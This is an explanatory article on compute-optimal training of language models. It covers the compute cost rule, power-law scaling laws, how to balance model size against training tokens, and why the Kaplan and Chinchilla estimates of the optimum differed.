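# Compute-optimal training: how the best trade-off between model size and training steps is defined, and what theory says about its limits

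## Background: loss, model size, training steps and compute

Compute-optimal training means dividing a fixed computing budget between the size of a machine-learning model and the length of its training so that the trained model's prediction error is as small as possible. A larger model can represent more complicated patterns, but each training step takes more computation, so fewer steps fit within the same budget. The question of how to divide the budget arose with large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) measured the best division by experiment. Hoffmann's group pointed out that developers can usually train a full-scale model only once, so they have to choose its size and training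 length beforehand. Theorists have since built simplified mathematical models in which they can calculate the best division instead of measuring it.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) likens training to fitting a straight line, which has two parameters, or a cubic curve, which has four, through data points. A classifier of pet photographs does the same on a larger scale, turning the 30,000 numbers in a 100-by-100-pixel colour picture into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Model size, N, is the number of trainable parameters, which runs to billions in large language models.

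The loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The solvable models in the theoretical literature mostly use the average squared error instead. In either case the loss that matters is the loss on new data, since a model might memorise its training examples, so researchers keep a separate test set to measure it.

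Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and an update moves each parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

Computing the slopes over a whole dataset before every update would take far too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates them from a small random batch of examples, drawing a new batch for each update. The batch size is the number of examples in each batch. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes choosing it as a compromise between small batches, which need less computation per update, and the full gradient, which is more stable. After t updates with batch size B, the run has processed D = t × B examples. For language models, D is the number of tokens.

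Training is slow if the learning rate is very small, but at a constant, more useful rate, the noise in the batches keeps the parameters bouncing around a solution, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) explains. The rate is therefore usually lowered during training, following a learning-rate schedule that depends on when the run is planned to end. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve, and found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. The loss partway through a long run is therefore higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end at that point.

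A run may also go through its data more than once. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) state in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that the number of distinct examples times the number of passes (epochs) equals the batch size times the number of updates. In one-pass training, every example appears once. Each batch is then a fresh sample, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and with a fixed batch size, training for longer is the same as using more data. Most of the theory of compute-optimal training assumes one-pass training. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), an application to particle physics, includes it in the definition of "strictly compute optimal". In practice, training is close to one-pass but not exactly so. Hoffmann's group trained their model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, going through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but using only about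 a fifth of the available news articles.

### What a training run costs

Compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning additions and multiplications, in a training run. For most language models, a simple rule gives C to within a few percent, and the rule can be derived by considering a single layer of the network.

A layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, needs two further matrix products of the same size. One gives the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's parameters, and the update uses these. The other gives the slopes with respect to the layer's inputs, and the layer before needs those to work out its own. At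 2 operations each, the backward pass costs 4 per parameter per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out this count for one layer, and the online guide How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* adds it up over all the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The total is the rule that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020:

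C = 6ND

Training a model of 1 billion parameters takes 2 billion operations per token in the forward pass and 4 billion in the backward pass. A run of 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 33 hours on a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second. With batches of half a million tokens, the run consists of 40,000 updates. The same number of operations could train a model of 500 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, or one of 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter run is close to optimal by one estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the best use of 1.21 × 10^20 operations is to train a model of that size on 20.2 billion tokens.

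The 6ND rule is an approximation, but its errors are mostly small. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass, as Epoch AI confirmed by counting operations in a small network. In a deep network this hardly changes the total. A larger error comes from omitting attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others in its context. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as the context length divided by eight times the width of the network. For a width of about 8,000, attention adds about 3% at a context of 2,000 tokens and equals all other compute at about 64,000. Hoffmann's group counted every operation for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

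Model size and the number of training tokens, D, need careful definition in two cases. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its many blocks, so the compute per token depends on the parameters active for that token rather than the total, which can be several times larger. When a run repeats its data, D has to count every repetition, because processing a token takes the same compute on every pass. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of distinct tokens by the number of passes.

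### Power laws and irreducible loss

Experiments on language models have repeatedly found that loss falls with resources roughly as a power law. If x is the resource (parameters, tokens or compute), a power law has the form

loss = a × x^(−α)

where a and α are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(loss) = log(a) − α × log(x). This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, which is why researchers plot such data on logarithmic axes and lay a ruler along them. The exponent α says how much a doubling buys: doubling x multiplies the loss by 2^(−α), whatever the starting point.

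Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss to 95% of its previous value, and doubling the data reduces it to about 94%. This small difference compounds with repeated doubling. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters or about 1,500 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take only four times as much of the resource. Because compute budgets for language models span many powers of ten, a modest error in an exponent leads to a large error in a forecast.

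A pure power law falls towards zero, but the loss on real text cannot, because text has many places where several continuations are possible. Similarly, even the best forecast of a fair coin, which gives each side a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.69 per toss. The loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data is called the irreducible loss. Kaplan's group had no term for it in their formulas, although they noted that their curves would have to flatten eventually. Hoffmann's group included one, identified it with the entropy of natural text, and estimated it at 1.69 per token, which is about the uncertainty of a fair choice among five or six tokens.

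That figure is specific to a dataset and a way of splitting text into tokens, not a property of language itself. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports 1.84 for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. The figure is also always an extrapolation, because no one has trained the unlimited model. It is estimated in the same curve fit as the exponents, so an error in one shifts the others.

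The excess loss is the total loss minus the irreducible loss, and the power laws in most later work apply to this excess. If the irreducible loss is 1.69 and the excess is 0.80, halving the excess lowers the total loss from 2.49 to 2.09. That is a fall of only 16%, although halving the excess is a large improvement for power laws with these exponents. On logarithmic axes, the excess follows a straight line while the total loss flattens out, so exponents fitted to the two are not comparable.

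*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents in scaling laws need not be universal properties of the data, and that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom. Maleki and colleagues add that the fitted constants change with the architecture, the data and the optimisation procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the laws as empirical models that are useful only within controlled experimental regimes. Even a power law that fits well over several powers of ten is weaker evidence about scales beyond that range than within it.

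### The trade-off at a fixed budget

Hoffmann and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts. The first arises because a model with N parameters cannot match the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The second arises because training stops after a finite number of updates on a finite sample. Increasing N shrinks the first part, and increasing the number of training tokens, D, shrinks the second. But compute is C = 6ND, so doubling N at a fixed budget halves D.

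On the same number of tokens, a larger model reaches a lower loss than a smaller one, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its account of the 2020 results. It also needs fewer updates to reach a given loss. Its only disadvantage is that each update takes more compute. If compute were unlimited, these experiments would have no optimum to find, and the advice would be to build the largest model possible and train it for as long as possible.

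Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, illustrate the trade-off with a random-feature model simple enough to analyze exactly. They measure compute as updates times batch size times parameters, leaving out the factor of 6, which changes only the units. They plot loss against operations spent, with a separate falling curve for each model size. The best size for a budget of 10^7 operations is the one whose curve is lowest at that point. With one example per update, three of the sizes compare as follows.

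| Parameters | Updates that 10^7 operations pay for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 6,250 | Long training, but the model has too little capacity and its loss stays high |
| About 6,400 | About 1,560 | Lowest loss at this budget |
| 51,200 | About 195 | Ample capacity, but training ends while the loss is still high |

Training the smallest of the three models for longer would help little, because its loss is already close to the lowest that a model with 1,600 parameters can reach. The largest model would still improve a great deal with more training, but it uses up its compute budget after 195 updates.

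A larger budget moves the vertical line to the right, where it has a new lowest crossing. Joining the lowest crossings for all budgets gives the curve that Paquette's group call compute-optimal. The way the best model size changes along this curve determines how to divide a growing budget between model size and data. If the best N grows as the square root of C, then D = C/(6N) does too, and the ratio of data to parameters stays the same at every scale. If the best N grows faster, the ratio falls as the budget rises, and a developer who kept the ratio fixed would train models that are too small.

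## What it means for training to be compute-optimal

Hoffmann and colleagues define the best division of a computing budget as a minimum under a constraint. Let L(N, D) be the final loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. Among all the pairs of N and D that cost exactly C, the compute-optimal pair is the one with the lowest L(N, D). When cost is proportional to the product ND, choosing N also settles D, which leaves one unknown:

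N*(C) = the value of N that minimises L(N, C/N)

Here C counts compute in units of six operations, so C = ND. A plot of L(N, C/N) against N is called an IsoFLOP curve because every run on it uses the same number of FLOPs, and N* is the value of N at its lowest point. The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss at each compute budget. If N* grows as a power of C, that power is the allocation exponent. The loss exponent is the power of C at which excess loss falls along the frontier. In one case of their random-feature model, Paquette and colleagues measured a loss exponent of 0.515, compared with 0.5 in their theory.

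### What the optimum depends on

Besides the budget, the definition of N* holds fixed the model family, training procedure, data, cost formula and loss. Changing any of these can change the optimum.

Transformers with the same parameter count N can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide, so the definition needs a rule that assigns one architecture to each N. For transformers, the choice matters little within broad limits. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

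L(N, D) should be the loss with the training procedure, including the optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule, tuned for that particular N and D. If the tuning is better at some model sizes than at others, the minimum of the IsoFLOP curve partly reflects the tuning. The formula for training compute matters most for small models, in which embedding parameters can be a large share of the total.

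The choice of test examples used to measure the loss can also affect the optimal model size. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) defines the optimum relative to a validation set, and distinguishes capacity-hungry skills, which favour more parameters, from data-hungry skills, which favour more tokens. A model that is the right size for average text may therefore be too small for a particular skill.

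### An earlier version of the idea

Researchers were studying how to balance sources of error under a computing limit before large language models existed. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split the excess error of a trained model into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best function in the chosen family and the ideal predictor. Estimation error comes from minimising the error on a finite sample instead of on the whole distribution. Optimisation error comes from stopping training before it reaches that minimum. They minimise the sum of the three by choosing the family of functions, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimisation, within limits on examples and computing time. They call a learning problem small-scale when the number of examples is the binding limit, and large-scale when computing time is. Compute-optimal training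 is large-scale in this sense, whatever the size of the model.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that, within a fixed time budget, optimising more accurately requires either a smaller sample or a simpler family of functions. An imprecise optimiser can therefore still learn well. Bottou and Bousquet show that stochastic gradient descent is slow to find the exact minimum on a given sample, but reaches a given test error sooner than more precise methods because the computation per update does not grow with the number of examples.

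In these calculations, however, the family of functions is fixed, so approximation error drops out, and so does the question of how large the model should be. Hoffmann and colleagues restore that question by splitting the excess loss into a size term, which is the approximation error, and a data term, which combines the other two errors.

### Deriving the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues assume that both terms are power laws:

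L = E + A × N^(−x) + B × D^(−y)

E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, x and y are positive constants. To find the optimum, substitute D = C/N. The excess loss becomes

A × N^(−x) + B × C^(−y) × N^y

The size term falls as N grows, and the data term rises because a larger model leaves fewer tokens. Setting the slope with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the balance condition:

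x × A × N^(−x) = y × B × D^(−y)

The left side is the gain from a small proportional increase in N, and the right side is the gain from the same proportional increase in D. At the optimum, 1% more parameters would therefore lower the loss by the same amount as 1% more tokens. If parameters gave the larger gain, moving some of the budget from tokens to parameters would lower the loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equality for any smooth loss with this cost formula, so the result does not depend on power laws.

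With power laws, the condition has an explicit solution:

N* = G × C^(y/(x+y))

D* = (1/G) × C^(x/(x+y))

where G = (xA/yB)^(1/(x+y)). The allocation exponent is y/(x+y). The resource with the smaller exponent has to grow faster, because its term is harder to reduce. Putting N* and D* back into the loss shows that the excess falls as

C^(−xy/(x+y))

The loss exponent is xy/(x+y), which *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also derives. It is smaller than both x and y because added compute has to reduce both terms at once, and when x and y are equal, it is half their common value. With the values that Hoffmann's group fitted, x = 0.34 and y = 0.28, the exponent is about 0.15, so halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

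### How flat the minimum is

Suppose that the excess loss is N^(−1/2) + D^(−1/4) and that the budget is ND = 10^12. The balance condition gives N^(3/4) = 2,000, so the best model has about 25,000 parameters and trains on about 40 million examples. The table compares this model with others that use the same budget, with values rounded.

| Size relative to the optimum | Parameters | Examples | Size term | Data term | Excess loss | Penalty |
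|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2,500 | 397 million | 0.0199 | 0.0071 | 0.0270 | 43% |
| Half | 12,600 | 79 million | 0.0089 | 0.0106 | 0.0195 | 3% |
| Optimal | 25,200 | 40 million | 0.0063 | 0.0126 | 0.0189 | none |
| Double | 50,400 | 20 million | 0.0045 | 0.0150 | 0.0194 | 3% |
| Ten times | 252,000 | 4 million | 0.0020 | 0.0224 | 0.0244 | 29% |

Making a model twice or half the optimal size increases the excess loss by only about 3%, because the change in one term nearly cancels the change in the other. For a model m times the optimal size, with m not too far from 1, the increase is approximately ½ × x × y × (ln m)² of the excess loss, so small errors in size have little effect because the logarithm is squared.

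The budget does not appear in that formula, so doubling the model size from its optimum raises excess loss by the same percentage at every scale. The increase as a percentage of total loss, which includes the constant E, shrinks as loss falls. This may be why the IsoFLOP curves in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, become flatter around the minimum at larger budgets.

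A small increase in loss can mean a lot of wasted compute. In the example, excess loss falls only as C^(−1/6), so an optimally sized model could match the loss of a model twice the optimal size with about 16% less compute, and that of a model ten times the optimal size with about 78% less. Kaplan and colleagues found that models somewhat larger or smaller than the optimal size need little additional compute, but this does not hold for errors of a factor of ten.

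Flatness also makes the optimum hard to locate. If the excess loss in the example were measured only to within 1%, any size from about 17,000 to 38,000 parameters could be the best. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) studies models trained on molecules written as text. Its fitted optimal size grows as C^0.69, from 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10^15 FLOPs to about 700 million at 10^19. Training every model on 20 tokens per parameter would make size grow only as C^0.5, from about 5 million to 290 million. The first size is twice the fitted optimum and the second is less than half of it, yet the loss stays within 1% of the fitted optimal loss throughout the range. A fixed ratio can therefore work well even when the optimal ratio changes with compute, so its success over a few powers of ten is weak evidence that the allocation exponent is one half.

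### Three losses that test the definition

The additive law gives one smooth minimum at each budget, but the definition of compute-optimal does not guarantee one. If the loss depended only on the product ND, L(N, C/N) would be the same for every N, the IsoFLOP curve would be a horizontal line, and every split would be compute-optimal. Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, proposes that language models come close to this. He tests how well a range of open models compress text and finds that the number of bits per character falls linearly with the logarithm of ND over more than three powers of ten. He also notes that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performs about as well as the older Llama 2 with 70 billion. Meta's report gives token counts of about 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, which puts the two models' values of ND within 5% of each other, although the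 smaller model had about 70 times as many tokens per parameter.

This evidence does not rule out an optimum. With the constants Hoffmann's group fitted, the additive law predicts total losses for these two models that differ by only about 1%, so a shallow minimum would produce much the same result. The models also learned from different data, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits part of its gains to better data. A proper test would vary N at a fixed budget and hold everything else constant, as IsoFLOP experiments do. Hoffmann's group found clear loss minima in theirs. Guo himself doubts that the relation holds at extreme ratios, such as a model of under a million parameters trained on a quadrillion tokens.

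Now suppose that the loss is the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive a loss of this kind, up to constant factors, from a theory in which models learn common patterns before rare ones. At a fixed budget, the larger term is as small as possible where the two are equal:

A × N^(−x) = B × D^(−y)

The IsoFLOP curve has a sharp corner there, so its slope is never zero, and the minimum has to be found from the definition rather than by setting the derivative to zero. With the numbers of the earlier example, the optimum moves to 10,000 parameters and 100 million examples, where both terms are 0.01. Loss rises much faster away from the corner than away from the smooth minimum, and doubling the model at the same compute now raises it by 19%. The allocation exponent is still y/(x+y), because the only change to G is the loss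 of the factor x/y. The two forms give the same exponents, but different optimal sizes, because a sum of two positive terms is never more than twice the larger one.

The third test is to apply an increasing function to the additive excess. Videau and colleagues raise it to a power:

L = E + (A × N^(−x) + B × D^(−y))^k

They call this the Skaling law. Because k is positive, a split that gives a lower value inside the brackets also gives a lower loss, so N* is the same for every k. Both the loss exponent and, roughly, the penalty for a wrong model size are multiplied by k. With k = 0.4, the penalty for doubling the model in the example is about 1% instead of 3%.

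The extra exponent lets model size and data interact. In the additive law, the benefit of more parameters is the same however much data the model sees. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss directly from the 404 Farseer training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there are more tokens. Fits to these runs and to a second set of their own gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On the second set, the average error in predicting runs well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% with the additive law to 0.7% with the extra exponent. On the measurements from Hoffmann's group, k was about 0.77 and the improvement was small.

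The optimum is unchanged only if A, B, x and y stay the same, and in practice changing the formula means refitting them. When fits to the Farseer runs are extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the additive law gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law gives 20 to 40. The algebra for finding the minimum is the same for both laws, so the difference comes entirely from the fitted constants.

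### What compute-optimal does not mean

A compute-optimal model stops training before convergence, the point at which further training no longer helps. It stops there because, past the optimum, the same compute would give a lower loss if used to train a larger model. Under the balance condition, the data term makes up x/(x+y) of the excess loss at every budget, and further training on fresh data could in principle remove all of that term. Its share is two thirds in the worked example and half when the exponents are equal. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Convergence is inefficient", and Hoffmann's group agreed, although it recommended much longer training.

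Compute-optimal training uses more data than a larger model would need to reach the same loss. In the example, a model ten times larger than the optimum could reach the same excess loss of 0.0189 on about 12 million examples instead of 40 million, but would need about three times the compute. A developer with little data and plenty of compute might prefer the larger model.

The definition of compute-optimal counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it, so a compute-optimal model is not necessarily the best one overall. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the largest model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, is approximately compute-optimal for its training budget. Meta trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal because they then perform better for the same amount of compute when run.

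### The argument for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and practitioners often summarise the advice as 20 tokens per parameter. The case for a fixed ratio rests on five premises:

1. The excess loss is the sum of a size term, A × N^(−x), and a data term, B × D^(−y).
2. The exponents are equal, so x = y.
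3. The cost of training is proportional to the product ND.
4. Developers use the same training procedure at every model size and tune it well at each one.
5. The supply of fresh data is unlimited.

The conclusion follows directly. Consistent tuning and unlimited fresh data mean that the same four constants describe every run on an IsoFLOP curve, and that the developer can choose any D. The additive loss and the product cost then give the balance condition. With equal exponents, x cancels from both sides and leaves A × N^(−x) = B × D^(−x), or

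D*/N* = (B/A)^(1/x)

The formula for the best ratio does not include the budget C, so the ratio is the same at every scale, and N* and D* both grow as the square root of C. This argument shows that the ratio is constant, but not that it is 20. With an exponent of 0.3, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.5 times A, and a 10% increase in B would raise the ratio by 37%.

The theoretical basis for the additive form is disputed. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the data term does not depend on N because the standard convergence rates for stochastic gradient methods do not depend on the number of parameters. But in the simplest bound in Bottou and Bousquet, which is for a linear model, estimation error is at most proportional to the square root of N/D, though they note that this is often pessimistic. If the data term had that form and the size term were N^(−1/2), enlarging the model would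 directly increase the data term, and the balance condition would no longer hold as written. N* would then grow as C^(1/3) and D* as C^(2/3), so the optimal number of tokens per parameter would rise with the budget. However, the Skaling law shows that the argument does not require strict additivity, since any increasing function of the additive excess gives the same ratio.

If the exponents differ, the balance condition still holds, but x no longer cancels, and the ratio changes as C^((x−y)/(x+y)). In the worked example, with exponents of 1/2 and 1/4, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the best ratio tenfold. The evidence that the exponents are equal is mixed. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) measured N* growing as C^0.52 and D* as C^0.48, against a theoretical prediction of C^0.5 for both. Taken literally, those figures mean that the ratio falls by about a quarter over the fit's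 roughly 1,600-fold range of compute. A shallow minimum would make that hard to distinguish from no change. In the Skaling fits, the best ratio falls with compute on the Farseer runs but rises on the second set. The fitted exponent of 0.69 for chemical models is much further from one half.

The compute per token does not have to be proportional to N for the best ratio to be constant. If it grew as N^p, the balance condition would gain a factor of p, and the ratio would be (pB/A)^(1/x), which is also constant. The ratio changes with model size if part of the compute per token does not grow with N. Suppose that this overhead equals the compute used by the parameters in a small model. Doubling N then raises the compute per token by only half, which favours larger models. With x = 0.3, the best ratio at that size is about a tenth of the value it approaches in very large models, where the overhead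 is negligible.

Poor tuning undermines the claim that the same constants apply at every size. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of learning rate and other settings. When they used the best of only 4 or 16 combinations at each scale, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If the extra loss from poor tuning shrinks with scale, it looks like part of the power law, so a fit to badly tuned runs gives the wrong exponents and therefore the wrong compute allocation.

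When fresh data is limited, the developer eventually cannot obtain the amount of data, D*, that the formula recommends. Extra compute then has to go into more parameters or repeated data, and the number of distinct tokens per parameter falls. The additive law also can no longer be relied on to predict the loss. In the formula proposed in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a finite dataset has a critical model size, beyond which the best achievable loss rises even with infinite compute.

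## How the optimum is measured, and why two measurements disagreed

Comparing several full-scale runs is too expensive, so researchers train many smaller models, estimate the best model size at each of several smaller compute budgets, and extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. The two groups disagreed even though both had trained transformers to predict text.

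### Three procedures

Hoffmann's group estimated the optimum in three ways. One of them, the training-curve envelope, uses the loss recorded throughout each run. The group trained each model size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. For each of 1,500 compute values, they found the run with the lowest loss. Plotting the model sizes of these runs against compute on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line, and its slope is the allocation exponent. These lowest losses all occurred in the last 15% of their runs, as expected if the loss partway through a schedule is higher than it would be had the schedule ended there.

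The IsoFLOP procedure uses only final losses. The group fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained a range of model sizes at each, with every learning-rate schedule ending when the run did. They then fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget:

loss = p × (log N)² + q × log N + r

The parabola's lowest point is at log N = −q/(2p), which gives one estimate of N* per budget. The allocation exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the nine estimates.

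The parametric procedure fits the additive law to the final losses of all these runs at once. It searches from 4,500 initial guesses for the constants E, A, B, x and y that best reproduce the measured losses. It measures the misfit by the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Substituting the fitted constants into the closed formula then gives N*.

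| Procedure | Allocation exponent | 10th to 90th percentile | Tokens recommended for 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 1.5 trillion |
| IsoFLOP parabolas | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 1.7 trillion |
| Parametric law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 4.1 trillion |

The three exponents are similar, and IsoFLOP experiments on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code. But for a model of 67 billion parameters, the parametric law gives an optimal token count more than twice as high as the other procedures do. Its percentile range is also suspiciously narrow. An error in the fitting caused both the high token count and the narrow range.

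### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the three procedures, the best model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

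The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a better optimiser (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different mix of data and a modified tokeniser. By the 6ND rule, the two runs took 5.9 × 10^23 and 5.0 × 10^23 operations, so their budgets were only roughly equal. Hoffmann's group also warned that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might have included more of the test passages.

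Even a perfect comparison would have given only two points on one IsoFLOP curve, which could show that 280 billion parameters was too many but not that 70 billion was best. The group ran a better-controlled test at 10^21 FLOPs, where their envelope gave an optimum of 2.86 billion parameters and Kaplan's formula gave 4.68 billion. They trained models close to these two sizes with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

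### Why Kaplan's exponent was higher

Kaplan and colleagues had found that N* grows as C^0.73 and D* as C^0.27. They expected almost all of the extra data to go into larger batches, which grew as C^0.24, while the number of updates grew only as C^0.03. With ten times more compute, the best model would therefore be about five times larger and trained for only 7% more updates. With a thousand times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger. Many developers followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

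Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the disagreement. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for all their runs, so the losses they recorded for short training were too high. This would make training on less data look worse than it is.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the procedure step by step, in more than 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay. The last column extrapolates each fit to Chinchilla's budget.

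| Procedure | Allocation exponent | Optimal tokens per parameter, over all budgets | Optimal size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

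The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and by about 90% for the smallest, where this layer is much larger than the rest of the network.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Kaplan's group used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small budgets, the best run would have used about that many tokens or fewer, so small models had to train longer than was otherwise optimal to get past the warmup. This lowered N* at small budgets but not at large ones, which made the fitted line too steep. Porian's group instead set each model's number of warmup tokens equal to its number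 of parameters.

The batch size caused a similar problem. With about 524,000 tokens per batch, the best runs at small budgets had only a few hundred updates. Porian's group tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting on small models, and used the trends to choose settings for larger ones. Small models did best with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, which Hoffmann's group had thought essential, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final value of 0.497 came from runs with no decay. Decay substantially lowers the loss at all the model sizes tested but has little effect on which size is best.

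How much each correction contributes depends on the order in which Porian's group made the corrections. The result may also be partly circular, because they tuned the optimiser for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour ratios near 20. They acknowledge this, and their further analysis suggests the effect is small.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the discrepancy to the way Kaplan's group counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models. Kaplan's N excludes the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Doubling the width of a transformer while keeping its proportions multiplies the parameters in its layers by eight, but only doubles the embeddings. In very small models, where embeddings dominate, the total size N therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the non-embedding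 size. The size term, N^(−x), then falls only as the non-embedding size to the power −x/3. Replacing x with x/3 in the formula for the allocation exponent gives

y/(x/3 + y)

With x = 0.348 and y = 0.366, this exponent is 0.76, whereas the exponent for total parameters is 0.51. The two exponents agree for very large models, where embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's additive law to simulate training curves for models with as few as 790 and as many as 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, about the same range as Kaplan's group. A power law fitted to the best simulated models had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used.

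They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The models are tiny, but the counting must explain the change because nothing else differed.

Both explanations add one vocabulary-sized matrix back into the count, but they differ in how much this explains. In Porian's sequence, adding the matrix accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34 in the exponent, while for Pearce and Song it accounts for most of the gap. However, the two explanations start from different exponents. Porian's group set out to reproduce Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to reproduce the published 0.73, which already included an adjustment for the large batches. Pearce and Song's simulation also includes much smaller models and assumes that all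 of them are equally well trained.

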